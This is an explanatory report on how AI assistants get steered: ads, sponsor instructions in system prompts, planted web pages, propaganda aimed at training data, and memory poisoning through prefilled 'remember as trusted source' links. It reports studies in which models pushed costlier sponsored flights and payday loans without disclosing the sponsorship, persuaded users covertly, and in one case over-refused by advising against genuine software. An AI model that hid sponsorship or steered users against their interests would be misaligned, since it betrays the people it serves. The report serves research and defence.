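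Separate systems can't rule out influence through training. If OpenAI rewarded its models for replies that led to more clicks, the models could learn to write in a way that sells, without seeing any particular ad. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, and its statement about helpfulness is a denial. The design also does little to control what happens after the answer. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that an assistant can guide people commercially through the links, tools and follow-up questions it suggests, without changing any facts. It also describes a reply about retirement that subtly favours actively managed funds over index funds. The reply mentions no product, so there is no passage to label "sponsored".

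In March, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said users dismissed few ads. In August, it said such measures remained strong. These figures could help identify ads that annoy people, but they can't reveal steering that users don't notice. In the *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) experiment, few participants noticed undisclosed ads inside a chatbot's answers.

The wording of the pledge has also attracted criticism. On the second day of the test, Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, called the ads harmless enough but likened them to the modest beginnings of advertising at Google and Facebook. He objected that OpenAI's announcement reserved the right to add formats, objectives and "new ways for businesses to interact with consumers". OpenAI also said in that announcement that independent answers would "always remain", so a new format would not by itself break the pledge.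 Formats have since multiplied. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. In August, the company had said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach people. In the advertising trade, a native ad takes on the form of the material around it, which in a chat is the answer.

### Other providers

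Google and Microsoft already had large advertising businesses when they began offering AI assistants. *LLM Ads Explained* reports that both show ads in their AI products from campaigns that advertisers set up for ordinary search, and that Perplexity, a search assistant, has dropped ads entirely. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), ads first appeared in Google's AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025 and spread to eleven more countries by December.

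Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of ads. It also bought a Super Bowl commercial in which, as AdExchanger described it, an unnamed rival assistant served "creepy" ads. The commercial was an attempt to win customers from OpenAI, but the policy is clear enough. For now, users who want to avoid ads in the assistant can choose Claude, Perplexity, or one of OpenAI's more expensive plans.

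An ad-free assistant can still promote a sponsor. These policies cover the companies' own apps, but many people use the same models through a shop's or travel site's assistant. Booking sites earn commissions, and a site could use the system prompt to instruct a model from any of these providers to favour the airlines that pay it most.

### What models do with a sponsor's message

Researchers have tested that situation directly by putting the sponsor's material into the model's input, which OpenAI says ChatGPT's ad system does not do. The results show how models respond to a sponsor they can read about, but they don't measure how ChatGPT has answered since February.

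In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt suggested, but did not order, that the model prioritise certain airlines. A user then asked for a flight on a fixed route and date, and the model could choose between two flights, of which the sponsored one was almost twice as expensive. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. They picked the sponsoring airlines at random so that a model's bias towards a brand would not distort the results.

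Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the dearer flight more than half the time. The averages for some of the better-known ones were:

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

Providers have since released newer models, so the ranking is of limited use for choosing an assistant today. The variation between models is more informative because they all received the same prompts. Rewording the instruction made no significant difference. Telling the models whose interests to serve changed how most of them behaved, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when the prompt told them to consider only the customer.

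On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. How well they served a user's interests therefore depended on a guess about that user's income, even if the difference could be defended because a few hundred dollars matters less to a rich traveller.

These models' omissions are harder to defend than their choice of flight. A site is entitled to promote its partners, and the models were doing what a business customer had asked, as OpenAI's rules generally require. A travel agent on commission might behave no better. In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor, and many models brought up the sponsored alternative anyway. Wu and colleagues count this as an intrusion, although some travellers might welcome another option. The researchers detected no false statements about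 either flight, but when models raised the sponsored option, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight in more flattering terms, but it failed to disclose the sponsorship in about 98% of the cases where it raised that flight.

The objection fails completely in the last experiment. The user was in serious financial trouble, and the prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Every model in this test recommended them in more than 60% of trials, except Claude 4.5 Opus, which did so in 1% or fewer. This exception shows that a model can decline to follow a sponsor's instruction when the product would hurt the user.

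Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and on two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, with a range of 17% to 81%. GPT-4o did so in 45% of trials, well below the roughly 71% implied by the original results, perhaps because OpenAI had updated the model between the experiments. The researchers replicated the finding about payday loans, with the two OpenAI models mentioning such lenders favourably or neutrally in essentially all of 200 replies.

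The replication also shows how easily such tests go wrong. A second language model judges whether each reply recommended the sponsor. In the first attempt, Maier and colleagues gave one of these judges too little room to finish its reasoning. It returned nothing, so the software recorded every reply as unclear and reported a sponsored rate of 4.7% instead of around 65%. Publishing that figure would have wrongly suggested that the models rarely recommended sponsors.

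The most practical result was that users who asked for a neutral comparison table first cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open-weight models and from 53% to zero on OpenAI's. The more expensive flight is hard to justify when both prices are in a table. The request works when there is a plain number to compare, as with flights or savings rates. The user also has to suspect that they need it, and it offers little protection to someone whose assistant has just suggested a payday loan.

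The prompts in all these experiments asked the model to help the sponsor, but a study of drug advertising suggests that an ad can sway a model without such a request. Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published *Ad-verse Effects* in The Lancet Digital Health on 11 November 2026, and Shryock (2026) describes it in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*. The team gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians, with and without a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement immediately before the case, and kept the patient's details and treatment options the same. Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the ad and 47.6% with it. In four cases, models went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it.

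The baseline makes this a better measurement of steering than most, because without it a reader might mistake 47.6% for the models' usual medical recommendations. The shift of 12.6 percentage points is also hard to spot in any single answer, because the models often moved between treatments that were all clinically appropriate. In a subset of written answers, they mentioned the ad only 29.9% of the time, though they repeated its claims more often. The ad was clearly labelled for the model, but the patient would see only the recommendation.

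The researchers could show only limited harm. Ads did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs, and the team did not study what patients or doctors did with the answers. Drug companies also do not advertise in assistants this way today. OpenAI barred ads near health topics during its test, and Adthena's *Pharma in Google AI Mode* found no ad from a major drug manufacturer among 50,000 US placements the firm collected in August 2026.

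The study strengthens the case for keeping ads out of the model's input, as OpenAI says it does, because even a labelled ad with no instruction attached shifted the choice. However, a user who presses the button for asking ChatGPT about an ad presumably gives the model the advertiser's text. The user may then ask which product to buy, and the text could influence the answer. An experimenter could test this by asking the same question after pressing the button and in a fresh chat, then comparing how often ChatGPT picks the advertised product.

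## Steering from outside: planted pages and altered memory

Advertisers need a provider's agreement to appear in or near an assistant's answers, but other outsiders can try to influence those answers without permission. A company can publish pages for assistants to find and cite when they search the web. A government can flood the web with propaganda in the hope that models pick it up from search results or training data. If an assistant has memory, anyone who gets a user to click a specially written link may be able to plant a lasting preference there.

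### Pages written to be found and cited

Marketers call the first method generative engine optimisation, or GEO. They often say it can raise a page's visibility by "up to 40%", the figure they quote most. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, reviewed 45 studies of GEO and traced the figure to the paper that named the field. For that paper, researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, 10,000 questions and the top five Google results for each. They rewrote one of the five pages in one of nine ways, then measured the share of the answer that the model attributed to that page, counting text near the top more heavily. Without rewriting, the page's share was 19.3%. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%, while stuffing the page with keywords, an old search-engine trick, lowered it to 17.7%.

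The 40% figure doesn't measure an increase in readers or in the chance of being found, since the page was already among the five. The five shares add up to 100%, so one page can gain only if others lose. When the researchers added references to a page, the fifth-ranked page gained 115% and the first-ranked page lost 30%. The researchers did little to ensure that the added statistics and references were true. Martinez concludes that none of the techniques in the 45 studies has a proven, lasting effect across platforms on whether assistants find a page or on what users do afterwards. The people selling GEO are promising more than anyone has shown, though it may work better than this suggests, because few of the studies looked for such an effect.

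Outsiders probably have the most influence over answers about small and obscure subjects. According to *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), assistants included a brand's name in their own searches 67% of the time if the model already associated the brand with the subject, and 11% of the time if it didn't. Those searches then returned the brand's own pages and other pages about it. A famous bank therefore has an advantage from training. A little-known credit union appears consistently in answers only if the search finds evidence about it, and the same would be true of a recently invented firm.

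Several people have tried something similar. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) reports that the marketing agency Fractl got AI models to recommend a fictional company in up to 100% of test runs. The neuroscientist Almira Osmanović Thunström invented a disease called Bixonomania and described it in a deliberately absurd paper, whose first paragraph stated that the disease did not exist. According to the fact-checking site SEE Check, chatbots repeated it anyway, and medical researchers then cited it as real. Both examples show what is possible, but they are the easiest cases, because nobody else had published anything about the company or the disease.

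*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which planted pages had to compete with real ones. The researchers asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced one to three of the top search results with pages promoting a chosen product. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the product, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash recommended it in 31.4%. The average across all 13 models was 13.4%. These models are no longer the newest, but the choice of model clearly matters, as it did with the sponsored flights.

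The planted pages were always among the results, so these rates leave out the difficulty of getting there. The full chance of a steered answer is a product:

chance of steering = chance that the assistant retrieves the page × chance that it then recommends the product

If a planted page turned up in one search out of ten, even the most susceptible model would recommend the product only about 3% of the time. Counting only recommendations misses some of the pages' influence, though. With the most elaborate set of planted pages, 15% of the answers that did not recommend the product still moved noticeably in its favour.

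Chen and colleagues also point out that a model may reject an instruction on a web page and still accept invented evidence from one. OpenAI's rule that web text has no authority only deals with instructions. It covers a page that tells the assistant to recommend Bank B, but not a page that falsely reports that Bank B has won a consumer award. The models recommended the product more often as the number of seemingly independent sources rose, whereas repeating the same source made no difference. Giving more weight to claims that several sources support is sensible for people too, but it fails for both people and models when one company owns the websites.

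A model can also be too suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model in the main test, advised users against a genuine piece of software in eight out of ten trials where nobody had planted anything.

Honest and dishonest GEO both change the text that an assistant reads, so the technique alone doesn't distinguish them. Martinez suggests asking whether the page is truthful, whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning, whether the publisher discloses its interest and whether the page contains hidden instructions. For example, a bank helps savers if it puts its 4% rate in a clear table so that assistants can find it, but manipulates them if it sets up three "independent" review sites that all favour the bank.

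### Risky shops in shopping answers

Fake shops turn up in assistants' answers without any researcher planting them. In September 2026 a company called Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, including Lululemon and Birkenstock: where to buy each brand, whether it shipped abroad and what its regional websites were. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%.

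Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, explains that the broad category of "risky" sites included shops posing as a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned web addresses that a fraudster could later take over. Podqi also counted answers that mentioned a site only to warn against it. About 9% of all 6,795 answers contained a risky site. Of these, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper, so roughly one answer in twenty overall recommended a risky site. In one case, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official Stüssy store and guaranteed that the goods were authentic.

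Podqi has a commercial interest in these numbers. It sells software that finds counterfeit listings and fake sites and starts the process of removing them, according to Comcast's *Inside the AI Engine Taking on the Global Infringement Explosion*. It also decided which sites counted as risky. The test is still worth considering, but a group that doesn't sell takedowns should repeat it. The figures also vary. The overall share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds in the same month, and Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) later gave Podqi's result as over 18% for "fraudulent or invalid" websites, without explaining how that relates to the lower numbers. Podqi used prepared questions and has no data on how many shoppers clicked or lost money.

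It is unclear how much of this is steering. Someone who clones a shop wants customers to find it, but may have built it for Google and reached ChatGPT by luck. Some of the bad answers apparently involved no fraudster, since the assistants sometimes made up regional shops for brands that had none. Answers about regional sites and international delivery were the worst, with suspicious addresses in 16% of them. Risky links were about half as common for well-known brands. This fits the idea that outsiders do best where few genuine pages compete with theirs, but it also fits ordinary error, because assistants have less information about small brands.

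The stakes are higher when the assistant does the buying. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reports that nine models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of 6,156 Christmas shopping runs, though Claude Opus never did. These results don't establish how often shoppers would encounter such a deal outside a test.

### Propaganda aimed at models

The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages, may not need human readers, unlike commercial pages, which usually depend on reaching a human customer. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign information operations, exposed the wider operation in February 2024. A year later, the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted 97 sites in the network and noted that they were unpleasant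 to use, with no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. The project inferred that the operators might be writing for the software that gathers text for language models, and called this "LLM grooming". It also considered other motives, such as saturating the web or making a claim more believable by repeating it from many apparent sources. An operator could easily have all of these motives.

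Some propagandists aim to influence AI models. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark is good evidence of intent, but we can't tell from it whether anyone has succeeded.

A common estimate of the network's output is 3.6 million articles a year. The American Sunlight Project counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours, an average of 213 each, and scaled up to all 97 sites and a full year. The estimate is rough because one Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the articles in the sample. The project thinks it is too low because the sample missed some of the busiest sites.

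Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) made the strongest claim about the effect in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. They work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, and tested ten leading assistants on 15 false stories the network had spread. The assistants repeated the stories 33% of the time. According to The Decoder, they debunked them in 48% of answers and were inconclusive in 18%. Sadeghi and Blachez's further claim that the 3.6 million articles are now part of what Western AI systems produce doesn't follow, because that number measures how much the network published, not how much any model took in.

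Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 prompts based on Kremlin disinformation to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, running each prompt four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the other answers citing Pravda expressed some doubt, but about a third presented it as one side of conflicting reports, and only one plainly identified the site as a source of disinformation.

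Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing up claims that a chatbot repeated with claims that it flagged as disinformation. They attribute chatbots' citations of Pravda to data voids, which are subjects with few reliable pages, so a search can turn up Pravda because little else has been written. Almost all of the citations came in response to narrow questions about details that the mainstream press hadn't covered, such as particular claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia.

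This explanation seems right about where the propaganda surfaces. It is less convincing as an alternative to deliberate seeding, since a network that publishes on this scale will be the only source for many obscure claims. The void explains why the page reached the user, but the publisher can still have put it there for that purpose. Lawfare describes how false stories exploit voids once they have spread across enough fringe outlets, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that somebody may create a void artificially. Their results do undermine the idea that ordinary users often meet this material, because a person would have to ask a very specific question on a neglected subject and the assistant's safeguards would also have to fail. Their study is small, with 13 English prompts on a single day, and the models are now old. Even so, the 33% figure is based on hand-picked false stories and does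 not estimate how often assistants repeat propaganda in general.

Neither audit shows whether the propaganda came from a web search or was already in the model. This matters because a provider can block a website from search results in minutes, but removing something from a trained model is much harder. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for Pravda in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. In November 2024 the archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site. A year later it held about 40,000, still a tiny share of the archive's billions of pages.

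Developers filter such archives, so a page in Common Crawl may never reach a model. To check, DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, gave a large Meta model the opening sentence of a known article to see whether it would continue the text word for word. The model reproduced most of a 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed US biolabs in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab could not properly test Pravda, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are later. So there is evidence that state propaganda can get into a model this way, but no evidence yet that Pravda's articles have.

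DFRLab also cites a 2025 study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. The documents taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is very different from changing their answers about Ukraine. Developers can also partly protect themselves. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers removed the Pravda domains from its training data.

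### A preference planted in memory

A planted memory only has to get into an assistant once, whereas a planted page has to turn up again each time somebody asks a question. In February 2026 Microsoft published an investigation of companies that were trying to plant memories in their visitors' assistants. When a user clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a website, or a similar link in an email, the user's own assistant opens with a request already filled in. The request includes an instruction to summarize the page and another to remember the company as a trusted source. The user gets the summary and has no reason to think that anything else happened.

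Microsoft's researchers reviewed 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found about 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, not hackers or scammers. One sold security products, and one prompt promoted a web address easily confused with that of a well-known site. Many of the prompts asked the assistant to treat the company as an authority in future conversations, and the most aggressive tried to store a whole paragraph of advertising copy. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools marketed as a "growth hack" for getting into AI memory. Some of these companies may have installed the button without thinking of it as an attack, although someone did choose to write "trusted source" into the prompts.

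Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many people clicked, how often an assistant stored the instruction or whether later recommendations changed. It reports that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some earlier behaviour no longer worked after protections improved. The count of 31 companies may well be too low, since it leaves out website buttons that never appeared in an email. Microsoft doesn't say how many links it examined, so readers can't convert the count into a rate. Microsoft also sells security software, and 31 companies is weak evidence for its view that the technique is "already widespread". Its most alarming example, in which a finance chief commits millions to a cloud supplier because of a poisoned recommendation, is invented.

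Still, the illustration helps show why a stored preference is harder to notice than a bad search result. The finance chief clicked the button weeks before asking for advice and has forgotten it. A bad search result comes from a page with a public address, which the assistant may cite. Other users may come across the same page and complain, and the provider can then block it for everyone. A preference saved in the assistant's memory for one user has no public address, and no other user will see it.

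The assistant also treats the planted line as the user's own wish, which memory is meant to help it follow. If the line praises Bank B, the user may hear about Bank B when asking about savings in March and again when asking about mortgages in June, and take the repetition as a sign that the bank is good. The assistant's trust can also extend further than the company intended. Microsoft notes that many of these sites have comment sections, so an assistant that treats the whole site as authoritative might give extra weight to strangers' comments.

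### Telling steering from ordinary error

One odd answer proves very little. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) points out that the same question, asked twice on the same platform, can produce different cited sources because the systems generate answers partly by chance. In Fractl's test, about half of the recommended brands changed when the researchers repeated the question. Martinez cites a 45-day study of four search assistants in which the day-to-day overlap between cited sources was only about 0.34 to 0.42. Overlap here means the number of sources two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two answers with five sources each, three of them in common, would score 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43.

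To find the cause, an investigator has to repeat the question in fresh chats, then switch off possible influences one at a time. Suppose an assistant puts Bank B first in 18 of 20 chats. If that falls to 4 of 20 with memory off, the cause is probably in the memory. If it stays at 18 without memory but falls when web search is off too, the cause is probably in the retrieved pages. If it stays at 18 with both off, the cause is more likely to be the training or the provider's own instructions than recent tampering by an outsider.

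Finding the place doesn't settle the motive. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an AI-generated summary, puts the number of companies in Microsoft's investigation at over 50. The software seems to have confused the prompts with the companies. It's hard to see who would gain from that, and anyone who opens Microsoft's report can correct it. Steering tends to look different:

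| Route | Signs of steering | Signs of ordinary error | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted pages | Several sites make the same claim and share an owner, who gains from it | An old or misread page, with mistakes that favour no one in particular | The cited pages, who runs them, and the brand's own list of shops |
| Propaganda | The same text on many sites, and no support for the claim outside them | One mistaken report that other outlets have corrected | Published lists of the network's domains, and public web archives |
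| Planted memory | A stored line that praises a company and that the user never wrote | A stored fact about the user that is out of date | The list of saved memories, and the full address behind a "summarise" button |

Mass-produced propaganda sometimes contains evidence of how it was made. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined 84 websites from an AI-driven influence campaign and found leftover instructions to the text generator on 50 of them, including a note confirming that an article had talked about Putin positively. Such leftovers are about as close to proof of intent as an outsider will get. Their absence means little, since a careful operator would delete them, and the partisan sites that pose as local newspapers may be better edited.

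To look for attempts to alter an assistant's memory, an employer can search its email and click records for links that open the assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". An individual mostly has to rely on the assistant's list of saved memories, which may be incomplete. If nothing on the list looks suspicious but the assistant keeps recommending the same company, asking again with memory switched off is a better test.

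## Testing whether steering changes what people choose and believe

Asking an assistant the same question again with its memory off can reveal that it favours Bank B, but not whether anyone opens an account there as a result. Some users would have chosen Bank B anyway, and others ignore the advice, so measuring how many people the advice influenced requires an experiment.

### How to build the test

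Suppose a researcher assigns each of 1,000 savers to one of two assistants by coin toss. One assistant has instructions to favour Bank B and the other doesn't. The coin toss spreads savers who already like Bank B roughly evenly between the two groups. If savers picked their own assistant, those who already liked Bank B might choose the one on its website, and the researcher couldn't separate their loyalty from the assistant's influence.

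The group with the neutral assistant is the baseline. If 30% of that group choose Bank B, compared with 50% of the group with the steering assistant, the steering moved about 20 people in every 100. Without the baseline, someone might attribute all 50 choices to the steering.

The choice should also have consequences for the person making it, because people take less care ticking a box on a questionnaire than moving their savings. After the choice, the researcher asks whether the assistant seemed to favour anything, and what, since asking earlier would make people suspicious. Finally, the researcher reveals the steering and lets everyone choose again. A saver who now switches to Bank A probably wouldn't have followed the advice if they had known about the steering. One who stays with Bank B may really prefer it, or may not want to bother changing.

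### A free book with a sponsor

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran an experiment with 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books. Each participant picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles priced between $2.99 and $10, and would receive it after the experiment. Software designated a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored, though no publisher had paid for this. Because the selection was random, sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others, and a person choosing without any preference would have picked one about 20% of the time.

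One group used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top of each page of results. The other four groups talked to an assistant running on one of five models: the Chinese models Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2, and the American models Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each time the assistant searched the catalogue, it got five matching books, one of them sponsored, and showed them in a row that people could swipe through.

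In the plainest chat version, the sponsored book came first but kept its neutral catalogue description. In the second, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to take the sponsored book. In the third, they kept that instruction but warned people that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled those products "Sponsored". In the fourth, they told the model to persuade people without letting them notice.

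| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Redirected per 100 users, compared with blind choice (20%) | Redirected per 100 users, compared with search placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books placed first | 22.4% | 2 | (baseline) |
| Chat, sponsored books placed first | 26.8% | 7 | 4 |
| Chat, active persuasion | 61.2% | 41 | 39 |
| Chat, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 36 | 33 |
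| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 21 | 18 |

The figures for people redirected are differences between two percentages, such as 61.2 − 22.4 = 38.8, or about 39 people in 100. These are net figures, so two people who switched in opposite directions would cancel out. Search placement is the more useful baseline for anyone worried about the move from search engines to assistants, since shoppers already encounter paid placement. To isolate the effect of the model's words, it is better to compare with chat placement, where the screen looked the same but the model was not told to persuade. By that comparison, 34 people in 100 were redirected.

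The chat format had little effect by itself. The 22.4% for search did not differ reliably from blind choice, and the 26.8% for chat placement did not differ reliably from search. Almost all of the effect came from the instruction to persuade, and the five models did not differ significantly in how well they carried it out.

Salvi and colleagues also examined how the models promoted sponsored books. When openly instructed to persuade, the models wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and were far more likely to use superlatives and to link the book to the reader's tastes. Demonstrably false claims were rare. The tactics most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats to the other books and describing them in flat, unappealing terms. The models adapted these tactics to each conversation, so the association doesn't prove that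 the tactics caused the choices. If they did, an assistant could steer people while saying little that a fact-checker could object to. For example, a savings assistant could praise Bank B in moderate terms and say only that Bank A "may not suit everyone".

Telling the models to hide their persuasion made them less one-sided, and about half as many people changed their choice. A sponsor who wants secrecy therefore makes fewer sales, at least with these models.

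The result for labels has attracted attention because it bears on any rule that relies on disclosure. With labels and a warning, the share of users who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that labels have no effect. Salvi and colleagues chose group sizes that could detect a difference of about ten points, and a rough calculation from their standard errors suggests the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 12 points to a rise of one. They also tested unlabelled persuasion in January 2026 and labelled persuasion in February, so random assignment within each study doesn't rule out other differences between the two groups. But even a fall of 12 points would leave nearly half of users choosing a sponsored book, more than twice the rate for search placement.

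### Noticing a bias and naming the book

After the choice, Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had perceived any bias. Those who said yes then named the products they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those named products that really were sponsored, and anyone who had perceived no bias scored zero. The average score for a group is therefore roughly a product:

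detection score = share who noticed any bias × share of the products they named that were sponsored

Under active persuasion, 22.3% of people noticed a bias, and 80.1% of the products they named were sponsored, which gives a score of 17.9%. Under concealed persuasion, 14.6% noticed something and were right 68% of the time, which gives a score of 9.5%. The score is lower than the share of people who were suspicious because it also depends on whether they named the right products. Suspicious people usually did, so the scores were low mainly because most people never became suspicious.

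The score is useful because some people who report a bias are only guessing. In the search group, people who reported a bias identified sponsored books 24.4% of the time, barely better than chance, so counting them as having detected the steering would be too generous. The simple share of people who reported a bias is better for estimating how many users might complain or look elsewhere.

The score for labelled persuasion was 35.1%, which is surprisingly low given that the answer was on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with the chatbot's arguments. Some participants may also not have regarded a promotion as "bias" once the researchers had told them to expect it. The question can't separate these explanations, so the score is poor evidence that two thirds of people overlooked the labels.

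### What a book worth a dollar can show

The researchers then offered each participant a choice between the book and a $1 bonus. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. After learning which books were sponsored, participants chose again. The share keeping their book fell by about five points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points with chat placement and by a negligible 1.2 points with search. A five-point fall means that if 35 people in 100 kept their book at first, about 30 still kept it after the disclosure.

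Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction. That seems too strong, because about two thirds of the participants preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. The comparison between groups could also miss a real difference. Persuasion redirected about 39 people in 100. If those 39 were ten percentage points less likely to keep their book than everyone else, the group's average would drop by about four points, and groups of 400 people are too small to detect that gap reliably.

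The persuaded readers may have lost little. All five books in each set matched the request, and the sponsored one was picked at random, so it was probably about as suitable as the others. In that case, most of the loss would fall on the writers of the other four books. This is still steering, but it would harm the user much less than recommending a savings account with a lower rate.

The result is also limited because participants risked none of their own money and the researchers asked them not to look the books up online, which removed the most obvious defence. Novels have no equivalent of an interest rate to compare, so the neutral table that worked well in the flight-booking tests would be little help here. The result therefore doesn't show that an assistant could redirect 39 savers in 100 to a worse account.

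Other features of the experiment could make its figures too low. It sponsored books at random, while a real advertiser would match the product to the customer. The participants were regular readers choosing something they knew about, while many people who ask about savings accounts or insurance are not experts. A single session of about 11 minutes also can't show whether months of good advice would make an assistant more persuasive, or whether its users would grow wary.

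Participants believed they would get the book when they chose it. Salvi and colleagues discovered only after collecting the data that they couldn't deliver e-books, so they paid people the retail price instead. This doesn't affect the choices the study measured.

The experiment measured how much an assistant can change people's choices when its operator tells it to persuade them. The tests on flights found that many models will follow a sponsor's instruction, but that doesn't mean operators are giving such instructions to the assistants people use today.

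### Ads that pass for advice

*You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot advertised products to people who were doing ordinary tasks, such as planning a diet, rather than shopping. The full account is in *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), later retitled *Ads that Talk Back*. The researchers' chatbot inferred a profile of the user from the conversation, picked a product related to the topic and worked it into the reply. Someone who asked for an exercise plan might get a recommendation for a particular calorie-counting app.

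The 179 participants did not know that the study was about advertising. Each used a chatbot with no ads, unlabelled ads or ads with a "Sponsored" notice. Each version ran on either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, which made six groups of about 30 people. About half of those shown the notice said they hadn't seen it, and only four people clicked on it. More of them asked the chatbot to stop the ads.

When the chatbot used GPT-4o, people rated the version with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than the version without ads. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references, and one praised the chatbot for drawing on "credible sources". Participants turned against the ads after the researchers revealed them, and 26 called such advertising manipulative. One participant who asked for help with a cover letter for a teaching job found that the chatbot had added a sentence about making classroom materials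 with Canva, a design tool. An employer would have read the ad as the applicant's own words.

Tang and Shin conclude that the ads influenced people's choices about products, but the evidence is weaker than in the book experiment. It comes largely from what participants wrote about themselves and their attitudes. They didn't have to choose a product, and only seven clicked on any link in the replies. With only 30 people in each group, a few enthusiastic participants could also change the ratings. The study is better evidence that people fail to recognise an ad inside an answer and may like the answer more because of it. The chatbot put an ad in every reply where it could find a remotely relevant place. Tang and colleagues think rarer ads would be less intrusive and perhaps even harder to spot.

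Tang and Shin advise users to look for labels, abrupt changes of tone and lesser-known brands, since a model would mention famous brands anyway. Users relying on the last tip would miss a famous sponsor. One of their participants noticed Coursera and LinkedIn in the replies and assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular.

People recognise some kinds of manipulation more easily than others. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative chatbot reply and a neutral one. Participants readily objected to replies in which the chatbot posed as an authority, pried into private matters, sounded overconfident or seemed to be selling something. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or accepted them as how chatbots normally behave, especially when they were concentrating on a task. A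 few people preferred a manipulative reply even after recognising it, because they found it comforting or convenient.

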